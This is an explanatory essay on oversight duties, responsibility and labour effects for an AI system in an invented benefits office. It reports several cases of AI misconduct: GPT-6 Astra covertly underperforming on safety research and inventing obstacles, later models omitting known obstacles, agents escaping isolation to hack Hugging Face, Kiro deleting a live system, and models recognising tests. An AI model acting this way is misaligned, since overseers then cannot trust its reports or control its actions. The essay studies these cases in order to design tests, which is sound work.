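Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the draft's Human Control Requirements, which cover in detail what models are authorised to do and how people can stop them. Models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not set their own goals, widen their access, bypass restrictions, hide traces of their actions from auditors or keep working after their authorisation expires. They should use only the access the task needs.

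The code ranks above the policies of the operator (here the benefits office), which rank above the instructions of a user (here the caseworker). The office could therefore adjust much of the system's behaviour but could not configure it to ignore a stop command. The model must fail a task if finishing it would mean breaking a rule. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* adds that a breach counts as failure even if it helped to get the job done. This matters because developers often reward models in training for finishing tasks, which can teach a model to treat a limit as an obstacle.

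The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude also puts human oversight ahead of helpfulness. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. It should not secretly hold back effort. If it declines part of a task, it should make that clear, but it need not always give its reasons, which a benefits office would probably want.

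The two companies differ most in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic explains its reasoning at length and lets Claude refuse on ethical grounds, so an office using Claude should decide in advance who receives such a refusal. Microsoft relies more on fixed requirements, which are easier to turn into a checklist. The difference is one of degree, since Microsoft also asks its models to weigh how likely and severe a harm would be, and Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions.

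Anthropic already uses its constitution in training, while Microsoft plans to revise its code before using it to guide development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and concedes that written objectives alone can't ensure that a model follows them. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes one of the company's consultation questions: "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?"

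### When a model does less and doesn't report it

OpenAI's findings from November 2026 show how a model can breach a duty without its developer noticing at first. Its researchers saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions on safety research tasks and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misalignment, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

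OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to check the suspicion. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two versions in each pair had the same technical content. They differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

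The gap was associated with ethical doubts in the model's written reasoning, and it grew by half when developers told the model to be careful. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. It also found that one automated grader used in training sometimes scored silent cutbacks above open refusal and full completion, but could not establish that this caused the gap.

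An overcautious model would have done much less damage if it had refused openly. One researcher made no progress for days on a project with Astra, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. If Astra had openly refused, the researcher would have switched on the first day.

OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the company's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A buyer who had checked the earlier model would therefore need to check the new ones too.

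Each written duty needs a test, which the office should score from its own records, not from the system's account of what it did.

| Duty | Rule for the benefits system | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within delegated authority | Open only the listed records, and ask a caseworker about any others | Put a useful but forbidden record within reach and read the access log |
| Report obstacles and doubts | List every required check that it did not complete, and what it assumed instead | Remove a page from a test file and see whether the report mentions it |
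| Refuse openly | Name the part it will not do, give the reason, and do the rest properly | Run matched files that differ only in wording that should not affect the work |
| Accept being stopped | Halt within a set time, reverse nothing by itself, and list finished and unfinished steps | Stop it midway through a test claim and compare its list with the payment and letter records |

To make the matched files, the office could copy old applications and add to each copy a note that the applicant has complained to a newspaper. If the system normally completes 97 per cent of the required checks, the office would need about 250 checks in each version to have a good chance of noticing a fall to 91 per cent, a six-point gap like the one OpenAI found. With five checks a file, that is about 50 files per version, or more if the missed checks cluster in a few files.

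Microsoft is preparing its own tests. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes an initial set covering 15 behaviours, each split into smaller features that graders can score. One scenario tests whether a model stops a file transfer without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. The published examples are synthetic conversations generated with one of Microsoft's own models, so a good score on them would be weak evidence of how a system with access to real payments would behave.

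Test results can also make a model look better than it is if it recognises the test. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. An office can reduce this problem by mixing realistic old files into ordinary work and ensuring that those files don't trigger real payments or letters.

### Whether people owe the system anything in return

Unlike Klein and colleagues' Compact, which binds every party, the four duties bind only the machine. The work itself also creates some duties for staff. They have to update the system when a benefit rule changes and deal with the cases it flags as uncertain, because the flags protect applicants only if someone reads them. The office owes this to applicants whether or not the system has interests.

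The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go much further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with people's. They argue that by default the two sides would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace. A ban on mistreating AI would barely change this, so they would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Both sides could then gain from continued trade and would lose those gains by attacking.

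An example with invented numbers shows how trade could deter an AI from attacking people, and when it could fail to. Suppose an attack gains the AI 5 units once and ends all trade, while trade brings it 1 unit a year and has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year. The expected value of trade is 10 units, so the AI does better by trading. If it later needs little that people can offer and gains only 0.4 units a year, trade is worth 4 units and the AI does better by attacking. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but the benefit may still be too small to keep the peace. The AI must also believe that people will honour its rights, and its property must not give it the means to win a conflict.

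*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also rejects obedience as a sufficient basis for living with AI. It adapts ecological models of mutually dependent species to people and AI, and adds a term for governance. In the simulations, governed cooperation is stable, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination, dependence with little benefit, or stunted development. These results follow from the equations Chakraborty chose, so they show that such a balance is possible in the model but are not evidence about how actual AI systems would respond to being given claims.

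Microsoft's draft code, by contrast, describes its models as "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The company accepts that the science of AI consciousness is unsettled, but argues that training models to imitate conscious states would make them harder to contain and control. This doesn't rebut Salib and Goldstein's case, which rests on human safety and would apply even to an AI with no feelings.

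A stronger objection is that claims could weaken the duty to stop. If a system could own money and sue for breach of contract, its lawyers might argue that shutting it down halfway through a contract was unlawful. Lawmakers could write an exception for shutdown, but that would make the system's rights less secure. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on those rights being secure enough to make peace worthwhile.

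Anthropic's view falls between these positions. It says it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, and in its constitution it promises, among other things, to explain its reasoning to Claude and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude. These promises give Claude no legal claim.

For a benefits office, the case for owing duties only to people is much stronger than the case for also owing them to the AI system, because the system has nothing to gain from trade and the office can replace it. Salib and Goldstein's argument would start to matter for systems that pursued stable goals of their own and that people could no longer reliably stop.

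### Rules for groups of agents

An office may soon use several AI agents on one claim, and duties written for a single system don't cover what the agents do together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation on an OpenAI security evaluation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation.

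Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The second column applies them to the invented office.

| Törnberg's principle | A possible rule for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | A team whose agent uses the shared log of known errors must also add to it |
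| Accountable and contestable authority | An agent that rejects another's work records why, and a caseworker can reverse it |
| Functional differentiation | The agent that decides a claim does not grade the decision |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | The checking agent runs on a different developer's model and answers before it sees the first result |
| Institutionalised criticism and correction | When staff find an error, the office reopens the decisions that relied on it |
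| Human direction and delegated autonomy | Managers set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to do routine steps |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | The office compares sets of rules on matched files and revises them |

"Reciprocal" here means contributing to something that everyone uses, and does not give the agents claims against people. Törnberg notes that an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, so reputation and penalties may not influence it as they influence a person. Identifiable people or organisations therefore have to be accountable for the agents, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

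Törnberg presents the principles as proposals to test, and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that applies five of them. The principles can conflict. Agents that share information can correct one another sooner, but they can also spread an error or coordinate in ways nobody authorised. Microsoft's draft code would require its models to communicate in ways people can understand, even with other AI systems. That would help an office read its agents' messages, but only on channels it knows about, and the agents in July had found a channel that OpenAI did not intend them to have.

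## Assigning responsibility when something goes wrong

Someone who wrongly loses a benefit because of an AI system can't collect damages from the system, so people and organisations have to answer for what it does. Officials usually promise "accountability", but the word covers four different things: causing the harm, having a duty to prevent it, having to explain it, and having to pay for it or face punishment.

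Different people can be responsible for the same error in different ways. Suppose a benefits system mistakes a one-off redundancy payment of £3,000 for a month's wages and refuses a claim. The provider's software caused the error. The manager who chose which decisions caseworkers would read had a duty to keep such errors rare. A caseworker has to explain the refusal when the applicant phones, and the office pays to correct the error. If the office says only that "the caseworker is accountable", she could reasonably think she has agreed to explain decisions, while her manager thinks she has agreed to take the blame for them.

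*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes similar distinctions, starting from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of the senses of "responsibility". It also separates the everyday duty to give reasons from a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens. In some US states, private contractors ran the digital systems that allocated welfare benefits, and could not or would not disclose why those systems had made mistakes. An agency relying on such a contractor could repay an applicant in full and still be unable to tell her why the mistake happened.

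### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He held that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally determines who has that control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

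A machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and so would have to change its moral practice and laws.

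An office can remove part of the problem by freezing the system between updates, as EASA wants for aircraft. Nobody can say in advance which files even a frozen model will get wrong, but the office can know roughly how many. In the invented figures, the system gets 3 per cent of regular-wage applications wrong, or 21 a week. Matthias considered whether knowing the error rate settles who is responsible and, in a footnote, concluded that it doesn't, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors.

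He is right about blame, since a manager who knows that 21 decisions will be wrong has not thereby wronged any particular applicant. But an organisation that expects 21 errors a week can still assign the other kinds of responsibility by deciding beforehand who will look for the errors, who will explain them and which budget will cover the costs. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on American federal agencies, calls for assigning responsibility in advance in this way, including to officials with the power to suspend a system and to someone who accepts responsibility if it fails.

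Guilt is the exception, because an office can't make someone guilty by naming her in a document before anything has happened. Some philosophers think it is tolerable that sometimes no one is guilty. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed. They also worry that people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to be careful. Both points favour writing down the expected precautions before deployment, so that an office can later judge whether a manager was negligent or just unlucky.

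### The moral crumple zone

People are often blamed for failures that nobody had much control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the organisations behind it, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also put off dealing with a filter that had been clogging for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, which Elish doesn't deny,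 but she objects that the public account left out these other causes.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an outage in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, instead deleted and rebuilt a live system. Customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be accurate, but Amazon had also designed its two-person approval rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents.

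Medsker and Virmani argue that requiring human approval can itself create a crumple zone. The approval gives the organisation a legal defence and someone to blame, even if that person lacked the time or information to object.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

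Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

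The car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in emergencies, because the company worried that false alarms would cause hard stops, and the car did not warn the driver when that second began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

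Vasquez was looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds. Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards where she had put the phone. She looked up about one second before the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

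Uber had made inattention both more likely and more dangerous. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

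The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency explains accidents but does not assign fault, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

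Prosecutors had to decide separately whether to seek punishment. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter gives no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The *Sentencing Order* (Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County, 2023) also requires her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

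Elish opens her article with this crash, but Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do. She had a working brake and a clear view of a lit road, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It seems fair that she had to answer for not watching. It is harder to defend that only she faced criminal charges, since Uber's last safeguard depended on a task that people do badly, and Uber had evidence that its own drivers were doing it badly.

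The crash was also not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because people had chosen the design and could have chosen differently. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep track of a person's earlier positions, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

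### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), published eighteen days before Herzberg's death, sets out what would keep people responsible for such systems. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments had endorsed it without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might only press a button when a light comes on, or might not understand what the system can do.

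They set two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes them as saying that this person needs a "proper moral understanding". Roughly, she must understand what the system can do and that she is responsible for its effects.

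Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a highly autonomous system could meet both. Having someone click "confirm" would not guarantee that a system meets either one. The Uber car probably failed the tracking condition, because a person in the road is one of the strongest reasons to brake, and the software could not treat someone crossing there as a pedestrian. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Vasquez knew her duty and Uber's engineers knew the braking rules, but Uber had no safety manager, and it is hard to identify anyone who understood how the braking delay, Volvo's disabled automatic braking and the inattentive drivers would combine.

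The benefits office can test tracking by changing one fact in copies of old files. Adding a hospital letter that explains a missed deadline should change the outcome if the rules allow that excuse, and changing the applicant's name should not. Someone still has to decide which reasons count. The treasury might want the system to respond to a suspicion of fraud, while a welfare charity would want it to respond to the risk of eviction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires the office to make that choice but does not specify which reasons it should choose.

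To apply the tracing test, the office can ask who could have explained the redundancy error beforehand. The provider's engineers may know that the model confuses one-off payments with wages without knowing that such a mistake stops someone's rent money. The caseworkers know about the rent but not about the model. If nobody knows both, the system fails the test even with a human in the loop. The office could fix this by making one manager responsible for the system, sending her the error figures every week and giving her the power to suspend it. Without the figures or the power, she would become another crumple zone, blamed for errors she had no means to prevent.

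*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept is still fairly vague and contested in law. Meaningful human control also helps more with deciding whether blame would be fair than with deciding who should pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act, while some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link. An office can therefore owe compensation for an error even when nobody deserves punishment for it.

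### Who should pay

Liability rules also influence what people do before anything goes wrong. Under a fault rule, someone pays for harm only if she was careless, whereas under strict liability she pays even if she took every reasonable precaution.

| Who pays | What this gives people a reason to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer, if careless | She checks harder, or follows whichever answer is easier to defend | She can't change the system or her workload, and the organisations that can have less reason to |
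| The deployer, if careless | It meets the standard a court would expect and keeps records to prove it | The applicant has to show carelessness inside an organisation she can't see into |
| The deployer, strictly | It weighs the cost of each error against the cost of preventing it | It pays for defects it could not have found, and may avoid useful systems |
| The provider, for defects | It fixes a fault for all its customers and warns them about known limits | It doesn't control local rules, staffing or review time |
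| Deployer and provider together | Each looks after its own part, and the applicant can claim from either | They may argue for years over shares unless good logs exist |
| An insurer, for a premium | It can demand tests and charge careless customers more | If everyone pays the same premium, customers have less reason to take care |

Some invented figures illustrate these incentives. When the office's caseworkers spend their time on the harder files, 600 regular-wage decisions a week go out unread, and about 18 are wrong. Suppose 12 of the 18 are wrongful refusals, and each costs the applicant £800 in late fees, borrowing and lost time, on top of the benefit itself. Reviewing all 600 decisions for 15 minutes each would take 150 hours and cost £4,500 at £30 an hour. If the review caught 8 of the 12 refusals, it would prevent £6,400 of harm.

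A strictly liable office would save money by doing the review if every applicant claimed. If only one in four did, the review would cost £4,500 and save the office only £1,600 in compensation, so the office would do better financially to let the errors happen. Strict liability therefore works only if the office has to look for its own errors and pay without waiting for a claim. Even then, the office wouldn't check everything. If each refusal cost applicants £400, the review would prevent only £3,200 of harm, and the office would sensibly skip it and compensate people instead.

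For benefit decisions, the best arrangement is probably for the office to compensate applicants regardless of fault, then recover the money from the provider if the product was at fault. Applicants then deal with only one organisation, and the office has a reason to choose the system carefully and allow enough time for review. Caseworkers should not pay for honest mistakes. The office's managers may hardly notice the expense, though, because taxpayers fund it. Taking compensation out of the budget of the department that runs the system, and publishing the total, would make the expense more noticeable.

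### The law in late 2026

European law only partly supports such an arrangement. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Medsker and Virmani note. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that a fault in an AI system had harmed them. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers and deployers but doesn't set up a scheme for compensating people.

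The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could use it, but someone who lost a month's benefit generally could not, and would have to rely on their country's rules on appeals and the liability of public bodies.

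The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from AI. Victims rely mostly on state negligence, product liability and contract law, and many cases settle, as the Uber case did. State agencies can often claim immunity from suits for damages, so an American applicant who wins her appeal may recover the missing benefit but not the late fees. An office in either place that wants to compensate people fully will usually have to commit to doing so in its own rules and specify the provider's share in the contract.

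### Whether "partner" and "teammate" blur responsibility

Some critics think the language of partnership makes responsibility harder to assign. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing software in human terms draws attention away from the people who chose its data, thresholds and uses. The phrase "AI makes a decision" conflates the system producing an output with an institution choosing to act on it. Brookings would reserve "decide" for the people or institution whose act has legal effect. Its examples are words such as "assistant" and "agent", but the argument applies at least as well to "partner" and "teammate", since human partners and teammates normally share the blame when something fails.

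According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish notes that people who promise that robots will work alongside humans emphasise fluid cooperation and shared control, but that shared control makes it harder to say who is accountable.

Courts and tribunals can reject an organisation's description of its machine. When Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him C$812, as Medsker and Virmani recount. They add that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal ready to hear it. Most people who receive a wrong answer never reach a tribunal, and the organisation's account of what happened may be the only one they hear.

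Avoiding the word "partner" doesn't protect the overseer either. Uber called Vasquez a vehicle operator, and blame still fell on her. Calling AI a tool may make a crumple zone more likely, because people tend to hold the user of a tool responsible for what it does. After the crash, Uber renamed its drivers "mission specialists", but putting a second person in the car and monitoring drivers' attention live probably did more for safety than the new title.

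The critics are right that loose wording can hide the people responsible, but "partner" is only one example of such wording. An office can call the system anything in training sessions if its letters and contracts name who acted. Instead of "The system refused your claim," a letter would read "We refused your claim, using a system supplied by [company name]."

### One wrong refusal, from start to finish

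The applicant with the £3,000 redundancy payment is refused in one of the 600 regular-wage decisions that no caseworker reads, and she falls behind on her rent. Before it switches the system on, the office could assign responsibilities as follows.

| Responsibility | Who has it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The quality lead, and whoever takes the applicant's call | The quality lead reviews 100 of the 700 regular-wage files each week; the call handler passes on any disputed income figure the same day |
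| Correct her claim | A caseworker | Reverse the refusal and release the payment within two working days, without a manager's approval |
| Correct the cause | The manager responsible for the system | Search for other claims with one-off payments, and send such claims to caseworkers until the provider has fixed the fault |
| Explain it to her | The same caseworker | Tell her which payment the system misread, and that nobody had read the decision before it went out |
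| Explain it to the public | The head of the office | Publish the number of wrong refusals, their causes and the compensation paid |
| Supply the evidence | The provider | Hand over the system's records for the claim within five working days |
| Compensate her | The office | Pay the missing benefit and her late fees without asking her to prove fault |
| Reimburse the office | The provider | Refund the compensation if the fault was in its product, as the contract requires |

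The call handler needs a formal duty because the weekly sample, which gives each regular-wage file a one-in-seven chance of review, would miss most isolated errors. If the same fault affected three claims a week, spread evenly, the sample would have about an 84 per cent chance of including at least one within four weeks. By then eleven other people might have lost money, so the manager has to search for similar claims as soon as anyone finds the first.

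Nobody in the table faces punishment, because nothing so far suggests that anyone was reckless. That would change if the provider had warned the manager in March about the fault with one-off payments and she had let the system keep refusing those claims until June. The office could then fairly discipline her, because she would have known about the fault and had the power to stop it. If she had asked to suspend the system and the head of the office had refused in order to meet a target, the head would be to blame instead. The caseworker who took the angry phone call would not deserve blame in either case, since she never saw the decision and could not choose which decisions she saw.

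## Giving workers a say and a share of the gains

The benefits office has given its caseworkers new duties, from deciding cases where the household is disputed to reversing wrong refusals within two days, without asking whether they accept them. Staff who had no say in an arrangement can quietly undermine it by approving everything or by not reporting the system's mistakes they know about. They also have reasons to be wary. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of American workers worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who already used AI at work, 42 per cent expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't.

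### Why employers may prefer replacement

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks employers have too much incentive to replace people and too little to find new things that people and machines could do together. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that workers keep their bargaining power when a machine helps them do things they couldn't do before, because the employer still needs them and they can insist on a share of what they produce. They lose some of that power when a machine copies what they already do. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people who depended on that money would have little power to stop a later government from ending the payments. The trap is a society in which most people have lost the economic power they would need to improve their position.

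The name "Turing Trap" comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test, which asks whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that building machines to copy people appeals to three groups. Researchers like it because a task that people already do is clearly possible. Managers like it because they can swap in a machine one task at a time, measure the result and cut their largest cost without redesigning the business. Policymakers encourage it by taxing labour more heavily than capital.

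He also thinks it produces less value in the long run. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their day, the Greeks would have had free clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. The argument holds for an economy over centuries, but it gives a manager with a budget to meet this year very little reason to delay automating.

In the benefits office, the planned division of labour gets 917 applications right a week, compared with 900 for the system alone. As far as accuracy goes, the caseworkers' bargaining power comes from those 17 extra correct decisions, and a better model could eliminate that advantage. Brynjolfsson points out that knowledge in a worker's head can't be taken from her and sold, but an employer can own knowledge once it is digital. The thousands of unaided decisions that the office collects for its deferral rule could also be used to train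 a system to take over the caseworkers' files.

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson set a stricter test than "augmentation". They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, and the last column of the table below adds invented examples from the benefits office.

| Type of technology | Their example | Good for workers? | In the benefits office |
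|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Depends on prices and demand | Software fills in the routine parts of a letter |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Depends on prices and demand | A new scanner reads payslips twice as fast |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | No | The system decides regular-wage claims |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter | Good for newcomers, often bad for experts | Call handlers decide simple claims with AI guidance |
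| New task-creating | Fibre optics and computer networks, which need skilled installers | Yes | Caseworkers trace a fault in the system across hundreds of claims |

Only new tasks pass the test without caveats. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work isn't always skilled. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the pay was low because most people could learn the work quickly.

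They also explain why a firm might choose automation that makes it less productive. In an invented example, a product earns £100, of which skilled workers get £60 and the owners £40. Automation cuts the total to £95 but lets the owners pay the workers only £45. The owners now get £50, so they gain even though the product earns less. Developers have similar incentives, because their customers want to cut costs and the field's highest goal is to build machines that surpass people at everything.

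Acemoglu and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. They say an automated tool must be nearly flawless to be useful. But an office would be tempted to use the benefits system alone even though it gets one application in ten wrong, because the office's caseworkers get two in ten wrong.

### One tool can help one worker and replace another

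In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object that nobody can sort technologies into those that augment and those that automate, because the same tool often does both. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phone maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell, but they also let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

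Their model shows when this helps workers overall. A job has two tasks, one of which needs a particular skill, so firms hire only skilled people to do both. AI then takes over the skilled task, and firms can hire anyone for the other. If there are many more unskilled than skilled workers, total pay can rise even though skilled workers lose their wage premium. If everyone already has the skill, total pay can fall. The effect on pay depends on who else could do the job, which a developer can't determine from the software alone.

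Expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it makes it less valuable. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, Joshua Gans points out that schools also spread expertise, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He also notes that Acemoglu and colleagues say only that schools "might" want to hire more teachers if they adopted an AI teaching aid, which is one of their own examples of pro-worker AI.

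A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble shows how one tool can have both effects. *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses results from 791 professionals who spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real products. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

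Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two without it. People with AI also reported more positive feelings about the work, and their proposals balanced technical and commercial ideas better.

This is augmentation for the person who keeps the job, but a manager may notice that adding a second person to someone with AI raised the score by only 0.02. The pairs worked together remotely for one day, and a second person may add more in a lasting team, for example because members train each other. The experiment also had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the remaining person was needed. Still, the result shows why staff should not take the word "teammate" as reassurance about their jobs.

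Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the line between helping and replacing workers is "trickier in practice", so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies. This difficulty is a strong objection to having officials approve "augmenting" systems in advance. It is a weaker objection to an agreement within one workplace, which can set the number of jobs, the hours and the pay without anyone classifying the software.

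### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent from November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

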